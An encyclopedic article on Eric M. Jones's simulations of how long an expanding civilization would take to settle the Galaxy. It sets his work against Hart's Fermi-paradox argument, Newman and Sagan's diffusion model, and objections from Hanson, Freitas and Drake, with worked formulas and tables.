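# Eric M. Jones's simulations of galactic settlement and his account of Fermi's question

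## The argument from the absence of visitors, and Jones's part in it

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that technological civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. The Galaxy holds at least a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old. If even a small share of its planets gave rise to technological species, many of those species would be millions of years older than humanity. A species that learned to travel between the stars, and whose settlements sent out ships of their own, could eventually occupy every useful planetary system, including the Sun's. Nobody has found such settlers here. How much their absence proves depends partly on the filling time, the time one expanding species needs to settle the whole Galaxy.

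Eric M. Jones, an astrophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, used simulations to estimate how long settlers would take to fill the galaxy. He also traced the origin of the question "Where is everybody?", which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked three colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950.

Jones began with simulations, publishing a two-page paper on the colonization of the Galaxy in the journal *Icarus* in 1976 and a second paper in 1978. Both used Monte Carlo simulation, a method based on random draws, to scatter settlement sites in space and then follow each one. In November 1979, a symposium at College Park, Maryland, discussed the failure to observe extraterrestrials. Jones's paper for it, *Estimates of expansion time scales*, reported that only extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or the range of ships could slow or halt an expansion. In 1981,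 *Icarus* published a nine-page account of the method directly after a rival study by William Newman and Carl Sagan, which estimated that filling the Galaxy would take much longer.

In May 1983 Los Alamos hosted a conference on interstellar migration. Jones and Ben Finney, an anthropologist at the University of Hawaii, edited the proceedings as *Interstellar Migration and the Human Experience* (Finney and Jones 1985), whose topics included the biology of small founding populations. While editing the book, Jones wanted a reliable version of the Fermi story for it, so in 1984 he wrote to the three surviving members of the lunch party. Los Alamos published their letters with his summary as a report, *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). He returned to the question of how long settlers would take to fill the galaxy in a chapter for the second edition of Zuckerman and Hart's *Extraterrestrials* (1995),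 a collection that grew out of the College Park symposium.

### Hart's argument

The astronomer Michael Hart had supplied the argument that gives the filling time its importance. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from an observation he named Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." Fact A allows for past visitors, provided that none of them stayed. Five statements set out the reasoning:

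1. Other technological civilizations arose in the Galaxy long ago.
2. At least one of them would have expanded from star to star.
3. The filling time is short beside the age of the Galaxy.
4. Settlers who reached the Solar System would still be here, or would have left traces.
5. Nobody sees any settlers or traces here.

These statements cannot all be true, because the first four together imply that the fifth is false. Hart accepted the observation, defended the statements about expansion, time and traces, and rejected the one about ancient civilizations. A critic who accepts that statement has to reject one of the others, and Hart sorted the possible objections into four groups: physical explanations, sociological explanations, temporal explanations, and past visits.

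Physical explanations for the absence of visitors depend on interstellar travel being infeasible. Hart considered a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, which would need 88 years to reach Sirius. Travellers might spend the voyage in suspended animation, have much longer lives than ours, or raise new generations on board. He estimated the fuel from the ship's kinetic energy, which at that speed is about 0.005*Mc*² for a ship of mass *M*, where *c* is the speed of light. Fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007*Fc*². If a third of that energy goes into the ship's motion, *F* comes to 2.14*M*, and ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. The ship must also brake on arrival, and it has to accelerate its braking fuel at the start, so the factor of 3.14 applies twice. The ship therefore sets out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which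 Hart thought modest. His calculation covers the energy needed, but not the price or reliability of such a ship. In his 1995 chapter, Jones put the practicality of interstellar travel first among the assumptions that could be drastically wrong.

In sociological explanations, extraterrestrials choose to stay away or destroy themselves before they can leave. Hart replied that any such explanation must apply to every species throughout its history. The inhabitants of one planet might prefer contemplation in 600,000 BC but change their minds a thousand years later, and their neighbours might never have shared the preference. This reply becomes stronger as the number of civilizations rises. If each civilization independently has a 90 per cent chance of never settling other stars, the probability that two civilizations both stay at home is 0.81. For 10,000 civilizations, a figure Hart used, the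 probability that all stay at home is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. The calculation does not apply if one cause affects them all. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, proposed such causes, including every lasting society's need to limit its population.

Temporal explanations say that the travellers have not had time to get here. Hart imagined humanity sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and the colonies doing the same. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would double that, and Hart rounded up to 2 million years and used that as his unit of time. The Galaxy is about 5,000 units old. If the travellers have not had time to arrive, the first spacefaring species took some 5,000 units to appear and humanity followed less than one unit later, which Hart called a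 remarkable coincidence.

The remaining possibility is that extraterrestrials visited in the past. If they first arrived within the last 5,000 years, as some enthusiasts for ancient astronauts supposed, the coincidence is even greater, since 5,000 years is a four-hundredth of a unit. If they came 50 million years ago, that leaves unexplained why nobody else came and stayed afterward. Hart concluded that humanity is "very likely" alone in the Galaxy and that a large search for radio messages was probably a waste of money.

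### Where Jones's work enters

Jones's simulations bear on the statement about how long it would take to fill the galaxy. Hart calculated his figure without a simulation, from the speed of the ships and a guess about the pauses between voyages. Newman and Sagan objected that he had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of the settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled space. They cited Jones's 1976 paper as one of those that had already drawn this distinction. A young colony has to grow before it can spare people and ships, and the growth may take far longer than the voyage.

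Jones included this growth in his calculations and got a filling time of 60 million years, with an upper limit of 300 million. His 1985 report uses the phrase "a few million years", but he is summarizing Hart there. Hart's 2 million years is one part in 5,000 of the Galaxy's age, while Jones's 60 million is about one part in 170 and his 300 million about one part in 33. In the argument from coincidence, lateness is therefore still an improbable explanation on Jones's figures, but much less so than on Hart's.

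Jones offered an opinion, but no calculation, on whether anyone would set out at all. In *Where Are They?*, Jones (1985) recalled that whenever he spoke about one-way voyages to the stars, somebody asked who would want to go, and somebody else usually volunteered. He had known New Yorkers who had never been west of the Hudson and never meant to go, while he himself had left as soon as he could. In the 1995 chapter he added that a single species with such adventurers would be enough to fill the Galaxy. This is reasonable up to a point, but it extends a trait observed only in humans to unknown species.

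The 1985 report covers the history of Fermi's question and tests none of Hart's statements. What Fermi meant at lunch doesn't affect how long it would take to settle the galaxy, but his question and Hart's argument have become confused under one name. According to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, the confusion apparently began in 1977, when the physicist David G. Stephenson used the term "Fermi paradox" in a paper that cited Hart's idea as one possible answer to Fermi's question. The article credits the argument to Hart and to the physicist Frank Tipler, who extended it to probes that build copies of themselves.

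### The Drake equation and the Great Filter

Expectations about the number of civilizations usually come from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate how many civilizations in the Galaxy are sending detectable signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system with planets, the fractions of these on which life, intelligence and signalling technology arise, and the average time a civilization keeps signalling. Jones noticed that one of Fermi's companions remembered Fermi reasoning in much the same way a decade before Drake.

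The equation has no term for settlement. The economist Robin Hanson made expansion central to the Great Filter, his name for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter gives rise to a civilization that visibly expands. The probability *p* that a given star system produces such a civilization is the product of the probabilities of many steps: a suitable planet, the first living cell, complex cells, animals, intelligence, technology, survival, and finally departure for other stars. With 10¹¹ stars in the Galaxy, the expected number of expanding civilizations is 10¹¹ × *p*.

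If the filling time were longer than the age of the Galaxy, 10¹¹ × *p* could be large and the Solar System still untouched. But if the filling time is short, almost any expanding civilization would have had time to arrive. If arrivals leave traces, 10¹¹ × *p* then cannot be much greater than one. This limits *p* to not much more than one in a hundred billion, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks.

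The filling time does not show which step that is. If the probabilities of the steps up to a technology like ours multiply to one in a hundred billion, humanity has already passed the difficult part, and the sky's silence is not evidence against our spreading to other stars. If they multiply to one in a thousand, a hundred million civilizations would have reached our stage and about one at most would have gone on to expand, so humanity's own chances would be very poor. An observer on Earth would see the same empty Solar System in both cases. Hanson therefore regards the discovery of independent life elsewhere, on Mars for instance, as valuable but bad news, because it would make the early steps look easier and the later ones harder.

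In a second paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) cited Jones's work of 1976 and 1995 among the population models of interstellar expansion and complained that the crucial features of such models usually rest on intuition. Authors who expect life to fill every niche, he wrote, assume cheap and fast travel, great wealth, and rates of growth and emigration at least as high as those of recent human history. They calculate a fast expansion and infer that extraterrestrials are very rare. Hanson gave Jones's 1995 chapter as an example. The description fits Jones's conclusion better than his inputs, because Jones regarded the growth of 1 to 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution as a temporary departure and chose a rate of 0.1 per cent.

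Hanson replaced intuitions about what colonists want with a selection effect. Whatever the first colonists want, the leading edge will in time belong to those whose descendants travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. These colonists use up the resources that support rapid growth and move on, and few remain far behind the front. In this model, a wave of settlement could have passed the Sun long ago and left a lone untouched system among large unused resources. This challenges Hart's statement about traces, and a short time to fill the galaxy does not answer the challenge. Astronomers could check the model by looking for abandoned debris and a distant wall of colonizing activity.

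### Freitas's objection

In *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, Robert Freitas (1985) rejected the inference, which he wrote out as a chain: if extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we probably observe them; we do not observe them; therefore they are not here and do not exist. The chain would be valid without the word "probably", but with it the conclusion does not follow, because a probable event may not happen. Freitas also denied that probability theory could repair the argument, since there are no statistics on extraterrestrials to work from.

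He is right about the logic, and Hart's bluntest version, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", is open to the charge. But Hart called that version incomplete, and his considered conclusion was that Fact A is "strong evidence", which can fall short of proof. Suppose the hypothesis is that an expanding civilization arose more than one filling time ago. By Bayes's rule, seeing no visitors multiplies the odds on this hypothesis by the probability of seeing none if it is true, divided by the probability of seeing none if it is false. The second probability is close to one. If settlers would escape our notice one time in ten, even odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If they would escape notice 99 times in 100, the odds hardly change.

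Freitas's other complaint is therefore stronger than his logical one. He estimated in 1985 that searches had left at least 99.999 per cent of the space around the Sun unexplored for objects of 1 to 10 metres, and 99.96 per cent of the Solar System's solid surface unexamined at that scale. Large habitats in the asteroid belt would look like natural bodies. The resemblance matters for Jones's argument because his settlers live in orbit, using starlight and material from asteroids and moons, and need never land on Earth, so Fact A alone would not exclude them. A population that had grown for millions of years should be harder to overlook than a single silent probe, but the argument then depends on how conspicuous its industry would be.

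Without statistics, the odds before the observation are a matter of judgment. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord accounted for this uncertainty by giving each factor of the Drake equation a probability distribution instead of a single best guess, as Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains. For example, if there is an even chance that the Galaxy holds a million other civilizations and an even chance that it holds none, the average is half a million, but an empty Galaxy is as likely as not. Fact A would then not greatly surprise anyone who had admitted how uncertain the separate factors are.

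## How Jones simulated the settlement of the Galaxy

Jones set out his method in "Estimates of Expansion Timescales", his chapter in Zuckerman and Hart. He thought the absence of settlers is significant if filling the Galaxy would take less than a billion years or so, but means little if it would take more than a few billion. He used humanity as his example of a spacefaring species and estimated how long our descendants would take.

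In Jones's picture, people first spread through the Solar System in orbiting habitats. Emigrants later leave for other stars in ships resembling those habitats, each carrying perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 people. The voyages last about a lifetime, and a message between neighbouring settlements can take 12 years. Jones thought no government could rule over such distances, since institutions on Earth had lost control of their colonies over much shorter ones. So in the simulation, each settlement grows and sends out emigrants on its own.

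### The algorithm

The calculation has four steps:

1. Scatter settlement sites at random through a test volume of space.
2. Let the population *P* of each settlement grow by α*P*(1 − *P*/*P*ₛ) a year, where α (alpha) is the growth rate and *P*ₛ the carrying capacity, the largest population the settlement can support. A small population grows by the fraction α each year, and growth slows to nothing as *P* approaches *P*ₛ.
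3. When a population passes a set threshold, let people leave at a rate governed by γ (gamma), the fraction that emigrates each year. Below the threshold, a settlement takes in newcomers and sends nobody.
4. Send the emigrants alternately to the two nearest open sites, meaning those still below the threshold.

Jones tried different rules for emigration and immigration and found that the details made little difference.

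Newman and Sagan objected to the earliest versions of the simulation. They argued that because the number of colonists was proportional to the number of full planets, the total population must grow exponentially and the front must keep accelerating. The rules in the chapter avoid this problem by limiting each ship's journey to 22 pc. A full settlement further than that behind the front has no open site within reach, so only settlements near the edge contribute to the advance, and the front moves at a steady speed.

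One of the printed inputs is almost certainly wrong. Jones gave the density of sites as 0.0015 per cubic parsec and their mean separation as 2.2 pc. For points scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.554 divided by the cube root of the density, which is 4.8 pc at a density of 0.0015 and 2.2 pc at 0.015. Elsewhere in the chapter, Jones cited his 1981 paper for an average separation of 4 pc and voyages of 125 years. The 4 pc figure also fits a density of 0.015, if "separation" there means the cube root of the volume per site.

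The higher density, 0.015 stars per cubic parsec, also makes astronomical sense. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) puts the density of stars near the Sun at 0.07 to 0.09 per cubic parsec, so 0.015 is about one star in five. This fits Jones's assumption that people would settle only around single stars of the cooler types. If the printed density were right, the front would move about twice as fast, because each voyage would go farther with nearly the same delay.

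The 22 pc limit on voyages has little effect, because at the corrected density about 670 sites lie within that distance of any settlement. With a range of only 2.2 pc, the average number of sites within reach is less than one. Jones found that when the range is about equal to the separation between sites, the home system and its first few settlements are likely to be isolated, and the expansion dies out. However, he kept his sites fixed, while real stars drift past one another. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that a model with fixed stars cannot establish that an expansion stalls for good, because moving stars carry settlements into new regions.

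### The speed of the front

William Newman, Jones's opponent in the 1981 exchange, found a formula that closely fits the results of the simulation, and Jones adopted it:

front speed = *d* / [voyage time + (1/α) ln(2α/γ)]

Here *d* is the distance the front advances with each voyage. Jones set it at 0.7 times the mean separation, since few voyages head straight outward. The second term in the brackets is the time a new settlement needs to fill up.

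A short calculation, which ignores how growth slows near the carrying capacity, gives the same term. A full settlement sends out γ*P*ₛ people a year, half to each of the two nearest open sites. After *t* years, a site with this inflow and a growth rate of α has a population of (γ*P*ₛ/2α)(e^(α*t*) − 1). It reaches *P*ₛ when e^(α*t*) is about 2α/γ, which takes about (1/α) ln(2α/γ) years.

Jones's preferred values were 0.001 for α and 0.0001 for γ. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so a settlement takes about 3,000 years to fill. The voyage of 2.2 pc at a tenth of the speed of light takes only about 70 years. Jones usually left it out, which shortens the formula:

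front speed = 0.7 × α × separation / ln(2α/γ) = 0.7 × 0.001 × 2.2 / 3.0 ≈ 0.0005 pc a year

The Galaxy is about 30,000 pc across, so the front takes 60 million years to cross it, in nearly 20,000 successive voyages. Even if ships arrived instantly, the filling time would fall by only about 2 per cent. Ships ten times slower, at a hundredth of the speed of light, would lengthen it to about 72 million years.

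Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the filling time in most cases, but the emigration rate has a much weaker effect because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. Newman and Sagan had proposed an emigration rate (γ) of 10⁻⁸, 10,000 times lower than Jones's value. In the formula, this only quadruples the filling time, to about 240 million years. Jones rounded the corresponding front speed down to 0.0001 pc a year, which gave his upper limit of 300 million years.

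The following results come from the full formula, with a separation of 2.2 pc and ships at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Growth rate α (per year) | Emigration rate γ (per year) | Time for a settlement to fill (years) | Filling time of the Galaxy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 530 | 12 million |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 | 60 million |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 12,200 | 240 million |
| 0.0005 | 10⁻⁴ | 4,600 | 90 million |
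| 0.0005 | 10⁻⁸ | 23,000 | 450 million |
| 0.000015 | 10⁻⁸ | 534,000 | 10 billion |

### The earlier estimate

Jones's first estimates of the filling time were shorter. In a short Los Alamos note written in 1978 or later, he cited his 1976 and 1978 papers and wrote that a civilization with ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could fill the Galaxy in 10 to 20 million years. Other researchers' accounts of the two papers agree. Newman and Sagan reported that Jones had found it very difficult to slow the front below about 10 per cent of the ships' speed, which implies a filling time of about 10 million years. For the 1978 paper, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give a front speed of 6 per cent of the ships' speed, which implies about 16 million years. With the later chapter's inputs, the front moves at less than 2 per cent of the ships' speed.

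Slower population growth would account for most of the change. With growth of 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 12 million years, which is within the early range, but Jones chose a rate one-tenth as high for the chapter. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, he had already argued in the 1976 paper that a species could slow its expansion at least tenfold by restricting its numbers. They add that the 1981 paper covered a wider range of growth rates and reached conclusions similar to those of 1978.

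### Growth and emigration in human history

Jones justified his rates with human history. For population growth, he relied on the demographer Ansley Coale and quoted 0.0015 per cent a year for hunter-gatherers and perhaps 0.4 per cent for the period from 8000 BC to AD 1, after the rise of agriculture. The second figure is impossible, because at that rate a single couple in 8000 BC would have had about 150 trillion living descendants by AD 1. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since growth of 0.04 per cent a year would have multiplied the population by about 25. Newman and Sagan put the average from the dawn of civilization to the mid-eighteenth century at roughly 0.05 per cent.

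The error matters because Jones defended his growth rate of 0.1 per cent by saying that actual growth had exceeded it ever since agriculture began. At 0.05 per cent, the time needed to fill the Galaxy rises from 60 million to about 90 million years. With Newman and Sagan's low emigration rate as well, it rises to about 450 million years, so Jones was too confident in his upper limit of 300 million. But his conclusion still holds, because even 450 million years is only a tenth of the age of the Solar System.

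A rate of 0.05 per cent may also be too low for settlers. In the model, α is the growth rate of a population with plenty of room, but a long-run average for the whole Earth includes many populations that had already reached the limits of their land, as well as losses to famine and disease. Settlers with advanced technology in an empty planetary system might multiply faster than ancient farmers did.

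Settlers might also choose to let their population grow much more slowly. Hunter-gatherers spread across the Old World while their numbers rose by only 0.0015 per cent a year. If settlers grew at that rate and emigrated at the rate Newman and Sagan used, they would need about 10 billion years to fill the Galaxy, roughly its present age. Jones acknowledged that the filling time becomes comparable to the age of the Solar System if α is below 0.0001. He replied, as Hart had to sociological explanations, that slow growth would have to hold for every technological civilization.

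For emigration, Jones looked at the movement from Europe to North America. He estimated a rate for the eighteenth century from population figures and noted that the rates between 1840 and 1930 were often higher. As much as 1 per cent of Ireland's population left in a year, and about a hundred Irish people a day landed at American ports for years. Jones had seen the scale of this movement in the National Library in Dublin, where he read the passenger lists for a single day in August 1859 while looking for an ancestor. He concluded that a rate of 10⁻⁸ grossly underestimates people's readiness to leave.

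For a settlement of a billion people, Jones's rate of 10⁻⁴ means 100,000 emigrants a year, enough to fill one to ten of his ships. The rate of 10⁻⁸ means ten emigrants a year, enough to fill a ship of 10,000 every thousand years. The Irish figures show that people will leave in large numbers when they are desperate and can afford passage, but they are little evidence of how many would board a ship on which they expected to spend the rest of their lives.

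The settlement of Polynesia was Jones's closest historical parallel to a migration between widely separated sites. The voyagers carried food for three or four weeks at sea, along with the coconuts, breadfruit, bananas, pigs, dogs and fowl they needed to start again on arrival. They reached Easter Island, 1,100 miles from the nearest inhabited land, only a few centuries before Europeans did. The island groups stayed in contact for a long time, yet their languages and cultures grew apart. Jones expected the same among the stars, where the settlers might eventually become separate species. He also pointed out that the parallel is limited, because no earlier human migration had an average journey that lasted a lifetime.

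His co-editor, Finney, was more cautious about drawing lessons from the past. In *Exponential Expansion*, Finney wrote that the overall record of human dispersal supports the idea of an expanding species bound for the stars, but that the fates of individual migrations raise doubts, and that nobody can specify how far the urge to expand will carry our descendants. These doubts are a problem for Jones's method. Historians know most about the migrations that succeeded, and his simulation gives every settlement the same growth and emigration rates for tens of millions of years. The expansion can survive many failures, though, as long as some settlements near the front keep sending ships.

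### Caveats

Jones warned that his calculations were based on extrapolation from humanity's past and speculation about its future, and that readers should view them "with suspicion". Cost was his main worry about interstellar travel. If a passage required more than a few years of labour per emigrant, he suspected that the emigration rate would be very low or zero. This figure excludes the cost of the underlying technology, which he thought must already exist for other purposes. Starships would have to develop from ordinary interplanetary transport, as airliners developed from earlier aircraft. Jones was fairly optimistic about this, since a Boeing 747 would have seemed impossibly expensive to the Wright brothers.

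The formula understates how much high costs could slow settlement, because it treats emigration as a continuous flow, so even a minute rate keeps the front moving. If γ were 10⁻¹², the formula would still give a filling time of about 420 million years. But a settlement of a billion people would then send out one emigrant every thousand years, and would need ten million years to fill a single ship of 10,000. If each new settlement had to wait that long before sending its first ship, the front would take far longer than the age of the Galaxy to cross it. Jones's result therefore holds at low emigration rates only if the wait between ships is short compared with the time a settlement needs to grow.

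Fast ships also face physical dangers. Drake (1985) discussed the idea that interstellar particles could destroy a spacecraft moving at a few per cent of the speed of light or more. He noted that the many studies of meteors do not support this idea, or at least suggest that the inner Solar System has no such particles. Slower ships would avoid some of the danger without adding much to the time needed to fill the Galaxy, provided that their passengers could survive the longer voyages.

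Jones's other caveat concerned where people might live. He and Finney considered a population that settles on comets scattered through interstellar space and uses stars only as way-stations. The comets' own motion would spread these people through the Galaxy. Jones and Finney divided the Galaxy's radius of 10,000 pc by a typical comet speed of 30 kilometres per second and estimated that the population would fill the Galaxy in about 300 million years. For his main estimate, however, Jones had used the full diameter of 30,000 pc. The comet dwellers would need about a billion years to cover that distance, which is at the edge of what he considered significant.

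The comet variant weakens Jones's argument in another way, because people who can live anywhere between the stars have no particular need for the Solar System. Jones conceded that in this case the absence of obvious settlements here would mean very little.

Settlers might also have left the Solar System alone on purpose, as a kind of wilderness preserve. In his Los Alamos note, Jones worked out how unlikely this would be. He used the word "poacher" for a civilization that would exploit the Solar System if it had the chance. Suppose that civilizations arise at a rate *R* per year in each square parsec of the Galaxy's disc, that each expands over a distance *L* and then stops, and that a fraction *f* of them are poachers. The probability that no poacher has reached the Sun in 4.5 billion years is then

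exp(−4.5 × 10⁹ × π*L*²*Rf*)

This is close to one only if *L*²*Rf* is far below 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Jones expected *L* to be about as large as the radius of the Galaxy. In that case, a preserve would survive only if the expected number of poachers arising within reach over the whole history of the Solar System were much less than one. Judging by human behaviour, he did not believe that *f* could be small enough for that. He preferred a very low *R*, which would make humanity perhaps the first technological society in the Galaxy, but added that "all is speculation."

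He held the same opinion in the later chapter. If forced to choose, he wrote, "I would bet that we are alone", although nobody could be certain without exploring a large part of the Galaxy and finding it empty.

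## What other models of settlement find

Other researchers' estimates of how long settlers would take to fill the Galaxy differ widely from Jones's 60 million years. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) attributes the differences to the assumptions behind the estimates. Newman and Sagan challenged Jones most directly. In their model, the settlement front moved about 500 times more slowly than in his.

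### Newman and Sagan's diffusion model

Newman and Sagan modeled settlement with a diffusion equation, which treats migrants as a continuous fluid spreading from dense to empty regions. They issued the work as a Cornell University report in December 1978 and published it in *Icarus* in 1981. They explained diffusion with a drunkard who staggers between lampposts, as likely to go left as right. Nobody can predict where one drunkard will end up, but a simple equation describes how a crowd of them spreads along the street. Biologists had already used such an equation for muskrats, which spread through central Europe after people introduced them in 1905.

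Newman and Sagan adapted the equation to settlers by letting the population grow up to a carrying capacity, as Jones did, and by making people readier to leave as their region becomes more crowded. In one dimension the equation is

∂ρ/∂*t* = αρ(1 − ρ/ρₛ) + ∂/∂*x* [*D*(ρ/ρₛ)ᴺ ∂ρ/∂*x*]

Here ρ is the population density, ρₛ is the greatest density the environment can support, and α is the growth rate. *D* measures how readily people move, and *N* sets how strongly crowding encourages them to leave. ∂ρ/∂*x* is the difference in density between neighbouring regions. Deep inside the settled volume, every world is full and this difference is close to zero, so there is almost no net movement, and emigration matters only in a thin layer at the edge.

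Newman and Sagan solved the equation numerically and found that the front eventually reaches a steady speed of *k*√(α*D*). The constant *k* is 2 if crowding has no effect (*N* = 0), about 0.7 for *N* = 1 and about 0.45 for *N* = 2. In three dimensions *D* is γ*s*²/6, where γ is the emigration rate and *s* is the distance between sites.

Newman and Sagan chose a growth rate of 10⁻⁴ a year, an emigration rate of 10⁻⁸ a year, and sites about 3 pc apart. This emigration rate is equivalent to sending out a habitat of 10,000 people, roughly a millionth of the Earth's population, once a century. They knew that eighteenth-century Europeans had left for North America at a far higher rate, but they thought interstellar travel would be too expensive for that. With these values, the settlement front advances about 10⁻⁶ pc a year, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft.

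### How long a civilization must last

At that speed a front would take about 30 billion years to cross the Galaxy, more than twice the age of the universe. Newman and Sagan asked how long the civilization nearest to us would have to last for its front to reach the Earth. They assumed that one new civilization arises in the Galaxy every ten years. The longer civilizations last, the more of them exist at once, and the closer the nearest one is likely to be. If they last 33 million years, there are 3.3 million of them, and by the formula the nearest is about 42 pc away (the report's text gives 64 pc, which does not fit the formula). The front needs roughly 33 million years to cover that distance, so civilizations with shorter lives would not have reached us.

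If the population does not grow at all, the threshold rises to 13 billion years. The settlers spread ever more thinly, and the front slows as they do. The same mathematics describes the heat of a nuclear fireball in its first moments. For *N* = 2, the radius grows as the eighth root of time, so reaching twice the radius takes 256 times as long. Zero growth requires that emigrants who reach an empty planetary system never increase their numbers there, which seems unlikely for a colony.

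Newman and Sagan argued for slow growth by citing a calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. If humanity kept growing at 2 per cent a year and expanded at the speed of light, in 500 years every habitable planet within 50 pc would be as crowded as the Earth. Growth would then have to slow because no ship could carry people away fast enough, so any society that lasts must control its numbers. Newman and Sagan also suggested that a species which had abolished ageing might avoid the dangers of space travel and need even stricter population control.

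Von Hoerner's calculation is also a problem for Newman and Sagan. If emigration cannot relieve overcrowding, population pressure is a poor explanation of why anyone would leave. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite this objection and add that population pressure probably does not explain most human migrations either.

The 30-million-year threshold explains the absence of visitors only if no nearby civilization expands for longer than that. Newman and Sagan conceded that civilizations a billion or more years old could have settled the Earth by now, even from much farther away, but they believed that the motives of such old societies would have changed completely. Their explanation therefore depends on a claim about behaviour that must hold for every old civilization, and Hart had already objected to explanations of this kind.

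A slow settlement front would not prevent individual visits. Newman and Sagan thought a neighbouring civilization with fast ships might send an expedition if it noticed Earth's television and radar signals, perhaps within a century.

The published 1981 paper may have given a much shorter threshold. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report it as 3 million years, a tenth of the figure in the 1978 report. If the other assumptions stayed the same, the nearest civilization would be about 94 pc away and the front would move at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ pc a year, 30 times faster than in 1978. Newman and Sagan would have gotten such an increase if they had allowed for the gaps between settlements, which a continuous-fluid model ignores. Yet Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also say that in the 1981 paper the time to populate the Galaxy could approach or exceed the Galaxy's age, and Drake (1985) summarized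 the paper similarly. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ pc a year, populating the Galaxy would take only about a billion years, so these summaries presumably refer to cases with slower growth.

### The dispute with Jones

Newman and Sagan's main complaint about Jones's early simulations was that full settlements everywhere sent out colonists, which made the front accelerate. In their own model, only worlds at the surface of the settled sphere send them out, so the radius grows at a steady rate and the population grows as the cube of time.

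They gave economic reasons for the difference. The old central worlds would need nearly all their resources to maintain themselves, and their ships would have to travel farther to find an empty system. Proposals of the time put the cost of an orbital colony of 10,000 people at well over 100 billion dollars, and a ship able to carry such a community to another star could cost more than Earth's annual economic output.

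The complaint is valid against a model that lets central worlds supply the frontier without limit. It matters less for Jones's results, because a settlement front cannot move faster than its ships, and his later version removes the problem by limiting voyages.

Jones replied in his chapter in Zuckerman and Hart that the diffusion equation does not apply to interstellar migration. Physicists use it for a gas whose density changes little over the distance a molecule travels between collisions. It fails at the front of an explosion, where the density jumps within that distance. Jones thought a settlement front resembles the front of an explosion, because a full settlement may be next to a nearly empty one.

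In his version of Newman and Sagan's solution, the population at the front falls away over a distance of about *s*√(2γ/α). With their inputs, this distance is 0.04 pc, about a seventieth of the distance to the next site, so the condition fails badly. The equation describes a gradual decline in population across a region where nobody lives. Jones's inputs give about 1 pc. This is still less than half the distance between his sites, but the violation is much smaller.

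Jones also objected that their emigration rate was far below the rates in human history. The same is true of their growth rate, which was about a sixth of the rate they quoted for humanity in the centuries before 1750.

### The two models on equal inputs

The two sides differed in both their equations and their inputs. The following table puts each side's inputs into each formula to separate the two effects. It is a new calculation, not a published result, and uses *k* = 0.7 for the diffusion model. Each entry gives the front's speed and the time it would take to cross 30,000 pc.

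| Inputs | Diffusion formula | Jones's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and Sagan's: α = 10⁻⁴, γ = 10⁻⁸, sites 3.2 pc apart | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ pc a year; 33 billion years | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ pc a year; 1.4 billion years |
| Jones's: α = 10⁻³, γ = 10⁻⁴, sites 2.2 pc apart | 2 × 10⁻⁴ pc a year; 150 million years | 5 × 10⁻⁴ pc a year; 60 million years |

Replacing Newman and Sagan's formula with Jones's speeds up the settlement front by a factor of roughly 20, and then replacing their inputs with his speeds it up by another factor of roughly 20. These factors depend on the order of the changes, because the two formulas differ by a factor of only 2.5 when both use Jones's inputs. The difference is larger when emigration is rare, because the speed of Newman and Sagan's diffusion front varies with the square root of the emigration rate, γ. Cutting γ by a factor of 10,000 slows their front a hundredfold but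 Jones's only about fourfold.

Jones's formula is the better guide when emigration is rare, since stars are separate places and a new colony can grow from a small founding group. With Newman and Sagan's inputs, it still gives a settlement time of 1.4 billion years. Jones thought the absence of settlers was significant if settlement would take less than about a billion years, so this result is somewhat above his threshold. Most of the difference from his own figure of 60 million years comes from the population growth rate. Explaining the absence of visitors by slow settlement therefore depends more on very slow population growth than on reluctance to emigrate.

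### Drake's objection about energy

Drake doubted that a sensible civilization would attempt interstellar settlement at all. He compared the energy needed to house a growing population by sending people to other stars or by building habitats in orbit around their own. A ship that covers 10 light-years in a century travels at a tenth of the speed of light and needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules for each kilogram. Moving a kilogram from the Earth to an orbit as distant as the Moon's takes about 6 × 10⁷ joules. The interstellar trip therefore needs about 7 million times as much energy per kilogram, and Drake estimated that braking at the destination would raise the ratio to about 100 million.

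Drake estimated that even a minimal mission would use a hundred times the annual energy production of the United States, or a thousand times if the ship had to stop. He was less optimistic about rockets than Hart, whose ship and fuel together weighed about ten times as much as the ship alone. Drake assumed a factor of ten for acceleration and another ten for braking, for a combined factor of a hundred.

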